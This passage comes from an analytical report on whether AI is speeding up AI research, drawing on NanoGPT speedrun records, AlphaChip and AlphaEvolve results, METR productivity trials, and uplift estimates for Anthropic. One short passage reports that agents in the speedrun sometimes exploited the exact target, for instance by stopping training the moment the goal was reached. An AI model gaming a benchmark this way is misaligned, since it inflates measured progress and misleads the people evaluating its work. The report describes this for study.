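The last row is unrealistic, but it gives an upper limit if the speed-up never exceeded 1.2x. The 3% case is more plausible, and even in that case AI accounts for 9% of progress between 2021 and 2024. So the view that the loop is negligible is close to right for AI assistance over the whole period. The limit does not apply to frameworks, and the researchers may not have counted AI-generated training data.

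### Why the data could not reveal a modest loop

A 1.2x speed-up would shorten a doubling time of 8.4 months to 7 months. Ho and colleagues report a confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is too wide for a change of that size to be detectable.

Their formula also assumes a constant rate of progress, so any late acceleration only raises the average a little. They ran a separate test for a trend break, comparing progress before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every cutoff, but usually only slightly, and the difference was large only for 2017. They call the test "statistically under-powered", and its last cutoff came before coding assistants were available.

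The accumulated effect would also have been small. If AI made progress 1.1 times as fast from 2021 through 2023, it added 0.3 years of progress, which would reduce the computation needed by a further factor of about 1.35. The total saving is uncertain by a much larger factor. Gundlach and colleagues cite Parker Whitfill's argument that the 22,000x estimate could be about ten times too high, because the models trained with the most computation also tended to have better algorithms.

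The image-recognition data have the same problem. If machine assistance had made progress 10% faster for all seven years, the saving without it would have been 31x instead of 44x. Stopping AlexNet's training earlier changes the result by almost the same amount.

More precise records exist for small models, notably from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. But Gundlach notes in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that these records do not capture improvements that depend on scale.

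## Improvements found by AI: AlphaChip, AlphaEvolve and the NanoGPT records

A modest contribution from AI can be hard to see in a long-run trend. It is easier to judge in individual improvements, because we can see how large each one is and which person or system made it. Google has reported results from AlphaChip, which lays out chips, and AlphaEvolve, which rewrites programs. The NanoGPT speedrun has a public list of nearly 100 records.

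### Chip layouts from AlphaChip

Google uses AlphaChip to lay out parts of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips it trains its AI models on, so AI directly helps design the hardware used to develop AI.

Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described AlphaChip in *Nature* in 2021. A block of a chip contains large components called macros, mostly memory, and up to millions of small logic gates. AlphaChip places the macros one at a time on an empty grid, and conventional software then fits the gates around them. The finished layout gets a score based on estimated wire length and crowding. Reinforcement learning trains AlphaChip to favour placements that lead to higher scores. It also trains on earlier blocks before it starts a new one. The team reported that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those engineers had spent months on.

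Google later published results for three TPU models.

| Chip | Blocks laid out by AlphaChip | Average wire length compared with engineers' layouts |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | 10 | 3.2% shorter |
| TPU v5p | 15 | 4.5% shorter |
| Trillium | 25 | 6.2% shorter |

Shorter wires save power and carry signals faster, but they don't raise a chip's performance in proportion. Even if 6.2% shorter wires gave 6.2% more computation per dollar, that would equal less than two months of progress at the recent rate of 49% a year estimated by Epoch AI. Like shorter design times, shorter wires would raise growth only while AlphaChip's advantage over engineers increased, as it did from 3.2% to 6.2%.

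Researchers dispute whether AlphaChip beats older layout software, whose effect is already part of the hardware trend. In 2023, a group at the University of California San Diego that included Andrew Kahng rebuilt the parts of the method that Google had not released and tested it on public designs. It often did worse than a commercial program and than simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that tries random changes and gradually stops accepting harmful ones. Igor Markov, another chip-design researcher, argued that the *Nature* paper had used weak baselines.

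Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had not tested the method properly, because it had skipped the training on earlier blocks, used far less computation, stopped before results levelled off and chosen designs for outdated manufacturing processes. Skipping the earlier training is a serious flaw, because the system is meant to learn from experience. But Google had trained AlphaChip on confidential TPU designs, so outsiders could not repeat the original experiment. Google's continued use of AlphaChip suggests that its engineers find the layouts useful. It doesn't show how much worse the best conventional software would have done.

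### AlphaEvolve and the value of a 1% saving

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better programs. A person supplies a working program and a way to score it automatically. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier versions from a database and puts them in a prompt, and Gemini language models propose changes to the code. It runs and scores the new versions, adds promising ones to the database and starts again. Bad proposals do little harm because a computer can reject them, but the method works only where a computer can score the results.

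Google used several of the results in its own computing. A new rule for assigning jobs to servers recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google included the change in a forthcoming TPU. The most relevant result for AI training was a faster kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a chip. METR's *Q* (2026), a survey of whether discoveries are coming faster, quotes Google's announcement that AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel by 23% and so cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

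Those two figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. If training takes three months, the actual saving means the next model arrives about a day earlier.

Ho and colleagues' measure of algorithmic progress would miss this saving, because the kernel does the same arithmetic in less time. The gain would appear as more training computation from the same chips. The saving still raises effective compute, and the table estimates how many such savings would noticeably change the trend. It assumes that efficiency would otherwise grow 3x a year and that each 1% saving adds to the previous ones.

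| 1% savings found by AI | Growth in efficiency per year | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00x | 1.00 |
| One a year | 3.03x | 1.01 |
| One a month | 3.38x | 1.11 |
| One a week | 5.1x | 1.5 |
| One every 3.3 days | 9.0x | 2.0 |

One saving a month would make progress 1.11 times as fast, similar to the speedup that the researchers surveyed in late 2024 estimated for all AI assistance at their companies. To double the pace, AI would have to find more than 100 such savings a year. These figures also assume that engineers would not have found the same savings themselves.

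Later systems have produced larger individual gains. METR cites OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a small helper model that guesses upcoming words. The helper lets the main model generate text more than 15% more efficiently. This saves computation when the model is run, including as a research agent, but does not cut the computation needed for training by 15%. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that their system, TTT-Discover, set new best results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. It has also produced faster kernels for graphics chips.

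METR expected results like these to speed up public progress on optimisation problems, but its August 2026 survey of seven long-running series found no clear acceleration in any of them. METR calls this "somewhat of a puzzle". The series include the NanoGPT speedrun, the chess program Stockfish and an image-recognition speedrun called CIFAR-10. An AI system from the company Hiverge had cut the CIFAR-10 record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but earlier records included jumps of similar size. Discoveries of software vulnerabilities, however, had accelerated sharply.

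### Who found the NanoGPT improvements

Every contestant in the NanoGPT speedrun uses eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach the same error in predicting unseen web text. The main track started from a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

METR (2026) classified the 77 NanoGPT records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. A METR researcher reviewed the code changes with help from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and judged where each idea came from and how deep it was.

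Techniques that contestants took directly from a paper or a software library made training 6.7 times as fast, which is more than half of the total speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Ideas that contestants had adapted substantially contributed another 3.0x, and ideas that originated in the speedrun contributed 1.6x. Only one of the first 20 records came from an idea that originated in the speedrun, compared with a third of the later ones. Contestants began by catching up with published research and then had to find more of the improvements themselves.

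Most of the gains came from changes that METR rated shallow or moderate, which account for about 21x of the total. Deeper changes account for the remaining factor of about 1.5x. Just switching to FlexAttention, a newly released piece of software, made training 30% faster. The one breakthrough METR names is Muon, a new optimiser (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters). Developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models.

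Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent, always together with a human, and all four come late in the list. The table combines METR's classification with the times listed in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026).

| Record | AI system | Change | Training time | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Better division of work among chips and changes to the network | 159.4 s to 157.5 s | 1.2% |
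| 60 | Locus | Several steps of the error calculation merged into one kernel | 106.9 s to 105.9 s | 0.9% |
| 69 | Aster | More efficient use of memory | 92.1 s to 91.68 s | 0.5% |
| 72 | Station | Larger parameter changes late in training and shorter texts early on | 90.96 s to 89.76 s | 1.3% |

Together, these records made training about 4% faster. That is roughly 1% of all progress up to record 77, or 6% of the progress from record 32 onwards. The average AI-credited record saved 1.0%, slightly less than the 1.3% average for all records in that later period.

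METR rated none of the four improvements as deep. But they resemble recent human records, and four cases are too few to conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people. Station also found that the compiled program silently ignored a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

The credits are an imperfect measure of what AI contributed. METR doesn't know how closely people directed the agents, how many attempts failed or how much computation the agents used. The credits may also understate AI's contribution, because someone who receives sole credit for a record may have used a coding assistant.

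### Whether the records came faster

Progress in the speedrun has been very uneven.

| Period | Training time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 min to 214 s | 12.6x |
| January 2025 to March 2026 | 214 s to 86 s | 2.5x |
| After March 2026, before the latest two records | 86 s to 68 s | 1.3x |
| Latest two records, by 28 October 2026 | 68 s to 6.7 s | 10x |

The speed doubled about every two months in the first period and about every 11 months in the second, when records credited to AI began to appear. Early progress was faster because contestants still had many published techniques to copy. Within the second period, METR found little progress from January to August 2025 and regular progress from September. METR thinks uncredited AI use could conceivably have caused the change. By August 2026, it had counted five records credited to AI but could not tell whether progress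 had sped up.

In June, Wang (2026) reported that an AI system from the company Recursive had lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. Brunborg's list goes from 79.2 to 76.26 seconds, with no record at 77.34. The organisers adjust times for differences between machines, so the list may include Recursive's contribution with a different time.

The record then fell from 67.56 to 39.9 seconds through a new optimiser, faster arithmetic, a large lookup table of word sequences and other changes. Brunborg later cut it to 6.7 seconds, a speedup of about 6x, which is more than all the earlier records since January 2025 combined.

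Brunborg's idea was to use the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table from 37 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text, recording which token tends to follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Most of the gain comes from ordinary short phrases, but the hints are especially helpful for text that appears too rarely for a model to memorize. The test text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that occur only a few times in the 37 billion tokens.

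These two records changed the trend sharply, but Brunborg's list doesn't show how much AI helped with either, so the change is not evidence of a feedback loop. It is also a poor basis for extrapolation, because the gain from first using ordinary processors can't be repeated, and nobody can predict from a list of 1% improvements when someone will find a 6x one.

### What an agent achieves for the same money

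In July 2026, METR proposed a way to compare agents with people directly. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent makes more progress per dollar than a human below that budget and less above it.

To apply this to the speedrun, METR first estimated what human progress costs. Two leading contributors said they had spent 142 hours on six records that made training 9.8% faster in total. METR used a language model to estimate the effort behind the other records from their code, then scaled the estimates up to match the contributors' reports. This gave about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. All human work on the speedrun up to April 2026 came to about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000.

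METR then let six AI models work on record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each model could use 32 H100 chips and had up to five days and $10,000 for running costs and experiments. When METR repeated the timings, the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made the largest final improvement, about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. METR estimates that $10,000 of human work would have produced an improvement of about 4%.

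The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human progress.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR suspects it underestimated human effort, because it could not fully count earlier research or time spent discussing ideas. One contributor estimated that such background work took 500 hours over a year. The agents probably also spent more than necessary, since 70% to 90% of the money typically went on experiments, many of them wasteful. METR thinks cheaper experiments would not have raised the final improvement much, because the agents ran out of good ideas.

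Its explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. They find the easy ones quickly and then slow down. Running the same agent again does not double the gain, because the second run looks for the same improvements. People are slower at first but can find a wider range of improvements.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes made by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and considered about 70% of them good enough to accept. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's more efficient way of loading training text, but they described most of the work as "fiddling with knobs", with little value for other models. Some changes exploited the exact target, for instance by stopping training as soon as the model reached it. The accepted changes accounted for only 50% to 60% of the measured improvement.

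The human estimates also provide evidence about β, the exponent for how fast ideas get harder to find. As training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, each further 1% reduction took about as much work as the last, which implies a β near zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The contributors said that good ideas were becoming scarcer but their intuition and software had improved enough to compensate. Coding assistants also improved over this period. Better tools may therefore have offset part of the rising difficulty, as in the growth models, in which case the true β is higher.

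### Newer agents

METR's figures may already understate what agents can do. The speedrun has another track that counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes mainly to the optimiser and its settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on this track for two weeks in May. They reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. That 2% gain took about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours of computation on H200 chips.

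By August, people had reached 2,600 steps, and Prime Intellect tested 18 models under stricter conditions for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. It cut the agents off from the internet and started them at 3,290 steps, so they had to rediscover known improvements or find others.

| Model | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 steps | 82% |
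| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 steps | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 steps | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 steps | 8% |

Fable 5 closed twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, the best model in METR's experiment, though it had 8.7 days instead of three. It was already ahead after 24 hours, at 3,010 steps against 3,180. Random variation made two runs of the same model differ by about 54 steps at that point, but the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is about three times as large.

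Prime Intellect found that most models proposed similar ideas and that the better models ran better experiments. These models measured the noise, repeated borderline tests and went back to rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed. None produced a fundamentally new method. Catching up with a known record is also easier than extending it, since the agents had evidence that a better method existed and their training data may have included parts of it.

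When METR started agents from a much older record, Opus 4.7 proposed to "apply known speedrun improvements" and named ones that people had added after that record. METR therefore based its estimates on record 78, because none of the models seemed to know about later records.

### From small models to frontier training

The speedrun partly resembles frontier research, since contestants work on the same parts of training as the large AI companies. Muon's adoption shows that an idea developed on a tiny model can be useful in a very large one. But a contest at a fixed small size gives little reward for ideas that help mainly at scale, as the transformer did, and may reward tricks that stop working in larger models.

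The headline speed-ups also combine different kinds of progress. METR cites two estimates measured from the original GPT-2 of 2019. In one, training on the same hardware became 707 times as fast, and in the other, the cost fell by about 75x. Both imply that the number of arithmetic operations needed fell by only about 1.6x to 1.7x a year. Much of the rest came from getting chips to do the same operations faster. Brunborg's record moves the contest further from ordinary training, because a large part of the final model's knowledge is stored in a lookup table.

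Ideas are much cheaper to test in the speedrun. A contestant can test one in minutes, and the two contributors METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computation for all their records. One said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". An AI company may have to spend millions of dollars on training to learn whether a new method works on a leading model. An agent that succeeds by trying hundreds of small variations would lose much of its advantage there. It could still screen ideas with small tests, or work on problems where experiments cost less, such as running finished models more efficiently.

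Public contests may also miss AI's most valuable contributions. AI companies have good reason to keep training improvements secret, and their staff can use models that outsiders cannot. Anthropic limited how much the public version of Fable 5 would help with frontier AI development, according to company documentation quoted by METR. AI could therefore be speeding up research inside these companies while public records improve at their usual pace.

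## How much AI speeds up researchers

AI can speed up research without being credited with any discovery, because much of its help goes to people who write code and run experiments. Measuring that help requires knowing how much the same people would get done without AI, which is hard to find out because people misjudge how much AI helps them and many programmers no longer want to work without it.

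### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment, which METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on their own large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks they intended to do, which took two hours on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

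The programmers defined each task before the coin flip, so AI could not improve the result just by making code longer or splitting a job into more pieces. Some earlier field studies found gains of 14% to 51%, but they measured lines of code or the number of contributions, which AI could raise in these ways.

| | Change in time per task when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
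| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The programmers took a measured 19% more time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% more. This corresponds to a researcher uplift of about 0.84x, while the programmers believed their uplift was 1.25x.

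Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and unclear evidence on the other ten. Several of the likely causes were specific to the setting, where experts worked on code they knew well and had to meet high quality standards. A researcher who writes a new program to test an idea may benefit more from AI.

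In an earlier trial, reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex programming task in the summer of 2024. AI reduced the time it took by about 21%, though the confidence interval was wide.

Both trials tested tools that are long out of date. The gap between perceived and measured help is more relevant today, because most later estimates rely on self-reports.

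### Why the follow-up trial failed

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks, but by February 2026 METR considered the result unreliable.

The raw data suggested some improvement. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning programmers, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more, and by an estimated 4% for the new programmers, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

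METR's trial probably missed much of the benefit of AI. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One programmer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI.

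A simple example shows how large the error could be. Suppose AI speeds up a quarter of a programmer's work tenfold and the rest by 1.2x, with the shares measured by how long the work takes without AI. If the programmer submits only the rest, the trial measures an uplift of 1.2x. The true figure is

1 / (0.75/1.2 + 0.25/10) = 1.5x

Even for submitted tasks, the timings were often doubtful. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the task had taken. One programmer never finished any of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

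METR thinks AI probably helped these programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the trial very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. METR asked about speed and value separately because AI changes which tasks people choose to do.

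Suppose a researcher using AI spends four hours on important work at 1.5 times the usual speed, then four hours on a data dashboard that would have taken 40 hours by hand. Without AI, the day's output would have taken 46 hours, so the gain in speed is 5.75x. But if the dashboard is worth only as much as four hours of important work done by hand, the day produced 10 hours' worth of value instead of 8. The gain in value is 1.25x, which is closer to what matters for research progress.

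The median reported gain was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording of the question. One of the value questions also covered other years, with median answers of 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027.

METR gives several reasons to doubt these figures. Two of the value questions should have produced about the same answer but did not. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed gains of at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI.

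In the 2025 trial, perceived uplift was about 1.5 times the true figure. If the same ratio held in 2026, a reported 2x uplift would mean a true uplift of about 1.3x. There is no strong reason to expect the same ratio with different people and better tools, but the example shows how much self-reports could overstate uplift.

AI companies have reported larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that the question was about projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

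Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, doubts that the uplift was 4x. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a 4x uplift as AI being as useful as having everyone at the company work four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the uplift by this definition was about 1.55x.

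### Inferring uplift from eight times as much code

Measuring code output is a way to estimate uplift without asking people to imagine working without AI. Anthropic's engineers merged a constant amount of code per person per day from 2021 to 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, they were merging eight times as much.

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what this increase implies if researchers divide their time sensibly. Kwa assumes that they spent half of their time coding before AI, and that AI does not speed up the other half. In the simplest model,

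research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

With eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8x.

This model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other work. Kwa tried other values, but they hardly changed the answer.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up needed for 8x the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
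|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.6x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.7x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.8x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.1x |

If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who can code faster will spend more of their time on other work. So if they produce eight times as much code, AI must have sped up their coding by much more than 8x. The extra code adds little, but faster coding frees up a lot of time for the rest of their research.

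If code is a good substitute, researchers spend more time coding. A smaller coding speed-up then produces eight times as much code, but each extra piece of code is worth more, so the two differences nearly cancel out. Kwa also considers elasticities below about 0.5 implausible, because researchers would then spend hardly any time coding.

The share of time that researchers spent coding before AI makes a much bigger difference. The simple model gives an uplift of 1.9x if that share was 30% and 4.3x if it was 70%. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median answer among people Kwa had asked.

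### Longer code and less useful code

The calculation also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If code at Anthropic is 1.83 times as long as before for the same work, the real increase in output is 4.4x, and uplift falls to 2.1x.

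Researchers may also use AI to write code that is barely worth having. Kwa gives the example of a tool that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors. An engineer estimated that this work would have taken a person four years. The fixes may have been very useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them, so it would be wrong to count them as four years of progress.

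| Assumption | Effective increase in code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| All code is worth as much as before | 8x | 2.8x |
| AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code | 8x | 2.3x to 2.7x |
| Code is 1.83 times as long | 4.4x | 2.1x |
| Both of the above | 4.4x | 1.8x to 2.1x |
| Code is 1.5 times as long, and half of it is nearly worthless | 2.7x | 1.6x |

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x. Code output rose from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa argues that longer code can't explain most of the later growth, since AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period. But the growth could also include more barely useful code, which gets easier to produce as AI improves. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the estimate and give these problems more weight.

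The count also includes people who contribute code but aren't researchers. If the largest gains went to people building products, AI research would have sped up less.

AI may also speed up work other than coding. If it does so by 1.3x, Kwa's estimate rises from 2.8x to 3.2x. Anthropic tested Claude's research judgement on past sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. In April 2026, a separate Claude model preferred Mythos Preview's suggested next step to the researcher's choice in 64% of these cases. In sessions where the researcher had chosen well, Claude models beat the human choice only about 20% of the time.

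### Later figures from Anthropic

LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that Claude's share of Anthropic's code had reached 90%, up from just over 80% in May, according to the company's October filing for its stock-market listing. Infobae reports that, according to the same filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

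Kwa's method no longer gives a clear answer for an increase of that size. The effects of different elasticities cancel out best when code output rises about 7.4-fold, so the result for 8x was stable only because 8 happens to be close to 7.4.

| Elasticity of substitution | Uplift from 8x the code | Uplift from 45x the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7x | 3.7x |
| 1 | 2.8x | 6.7x |
| 2 | 2.9x | 12x |

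Useful output per engineer is also unlikely to have risen more than fivefold in one quarter. Agents may have produced a lot of code that adds little, or Anthropic may have counted code differently in the two publications.

AI can write a large share of engineers' code without raising their productivity by a similar amount. In October 2025, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to write code of very little value.

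Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed a broader measure, the share of AI research and development that AI performs itself. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that the company put Claude's share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work.

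If people would otherwise have done that 26% themselves, and it now takes none of their time, they can do about 1.35 times as much in total (1/0.74). But this estimate leaves out AI's help with the other 74%. In the first quarter of 2026, when Claude led almost none of the research, engineers were already producing 5.8 times as much code as before. AI's contribution then therefore came almost entirely from helping with work that people led. The share of research that AI leads may become a better measure of uplift as agents take over whole projects.

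### From researcher uplift to research speed-up

Faster researchers still need computation to test their ideas. Greenblatt estimates the effect with a formula in which both inputs matter:

pace of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so if everyone works twice as fast and has twice as much computation, progress is twice as fast. If only the researchers speed up, the uplift needed to double the pace is

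2^(1/0.55) = 3.5x

Kwa's figure of 2.8x would make algorithmic progress about 1.8 times as fast. The formula gives only the immediate effect on the pace of progress. It doesn't include how much harder later ideas are to find, which β represents in the idea production function.

Greenblatt is uncertain about the exponents and considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. Doubling the pace would take a 2.7x uplift with an exponent of 0.7 and about a 10x uplift with 0.3.

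Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to growth in training computation, which faster researchers do not directly speed up. With an uplift of 4x, algorithmic progress is about 2.15 times as fast, and overall progress is

2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 = about 1.75 times as fast

By this calculation, the overall pace of AI progress doubles only at an uplift of 5.3x. Kwa puts Anthropic's threshold at 3.5x, but that threshold applies to the overall pace, so 5.3x is the better comparison.

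### If computation is a tighter bottleneck

Anthropic expected uplift to matter much less. In its system card for Mythos Preview, it estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or 40x if the observed uplift was 4x. Greenblatt's formula gives this result only if the exponent on labour is about 0.25.

More time to think and write code may not replace large experiments, which would make those experiments a tight bottleneck. Companies can also run into other bottlenecks. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck as AI wrote more code, and employees now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

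The table shows what this would do by comparing Greenblatt's formula, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation is 1, with a version where it is 0.5.

| Researcher uplift | Speed-up of algorithmic progress, elasticity 1 | Speed-up of algorithmic progress, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.25x | 1.22x |
| 2x | 1.5x | 1.4x |
| 4x | 2.1x | 1.7x |
| 11x | 3.7x | 2.0x |
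| 40x | 7.6x | 2.2x |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.2x |

At an uplift of 2x or less, the two versions give similar results. A tight bottleneck would therefore change estimates of AI's past contribution only slightly, but it would greatly reduce the acceleration we should expect once AI does most of the research. It is hard to tell from past data which version is right, and the company data that Whitfill and Wu studied fit both.

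Greenblatt is very sceptical of Anthropic's claim and expects a 40x uplift to speed up progress by much more than 2x. One possible explanation for the disagreement is that Anthropic did not treat its staff's 4x answer as a literal measure of uplift, in which case 40x on the same scale would not be literal either. Greenblatt asked the company to publish the model behind its estimate or let outsiders review it.

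Kwa responds that computation is growing too. If it triples every year, total research input grows by about 1.6x a year, even without further uplift. If computation grew eightfold while uplift reached 3.5x, research input would be 5.1 times as high. Kwa describes this as progress becoming 5.1 times as fast, but that doesn't account for new ideas getting harder to find. Some of the growth in computation may be needed just to keep up the old pace.

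In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) think compute bottlenecks and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could reduce the acceleration, but they still consider some speed-up plausible. They recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time and how compute is allocated. Tracking time would also help test Kwa's estimate, because the share of time researchers now spend coding shows how easily code substitutes for other work.

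### AI's contribution in 2024, 2025 and 2026

Greenblatt's exponents and his two-thirds share for algorithms can be used to convert each estimate of uplift into a rough figure for how much AI sped up overall progress. The table assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. The estimates based on code output are probably too high because they count every line as equally valuable.

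| Period | Basis for the estimate | Researcher uplift | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Google trial | 1.1x | 1.07x | 1.04x |
| March 2025 | Value gain recalled in METR's survey | 1.3x | 1.16x | 1.10x |
| Late 2025 | 2.5x the code at Anthropic | 1.6x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| Spring 2026 | Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic | 1.55x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
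| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8x the code at Anthropic | 2.4x | 1.6x | 1.4x |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8x the code at Anthropic | 2.8x | 1.8x | 1.5x |

At a speed-up of 1.04x, AI added about two weeks of progress in 2024, far too little to explain why capabilities began improving faster that year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024 and finds that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index rose 90% faster after that than before. For AI assistance to have caused this, researchers would have needed an uplift of about 4.7x in 2024. The spread of reasoning models is a much better explanation.

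The evidence for 2025 is mixed. METR's trial found a slowdown early in the year, people METR surveyed remembered a modest gain, and code output at Anthropic rose sharply late in the year. If the speed-up averaged 1.1x, AI added about five weeks of progress over the year.

The estimates for Anthropic imply that AI added between 5 and 12 weeks of progress in the first half of 2026. Other companies may have gained less, because Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview, which the company had not released to the public. The effect would also appear later in capability scores, because developers have to train a model before anyone can test it. The estimates of added progress are inferred from how much people produce, whereas METR, in its November assessment of Anthropic, looks for acceleration in AI research and development as a whole.

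A trend fitted to data from 2024 and early 2025 therefore includes little help from AI, so a forecaster can add nearly all of the later speed-up to it. A trend fitted to progress in mid-2026 already includes more of the speed-up, which leaves less to add. If AI made progress 1.5 times as fast in mid-2026 as it would have been without AI, and later makes it twice as fast, the growth rate rises by only a third from its 2026 level. If the mid-2026 figure was 1.2 times, Greenblatt's lower estimate, the growth rate rises by about two-thirds.

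## Anthropic's faster progress since October 2025

Estimates of researcher uplift start from how much people get done and infer how much faster AI should be improving. In autumn 2026, METR instead measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, then judged how much of the change was due to AI. It concluded that the pace of progress had roughly doubled and that AI was now the main reason. If METR is right, Anthropic is the clearest case so far of a feedback loop pushing progress above its past trend.

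### The capabilities index

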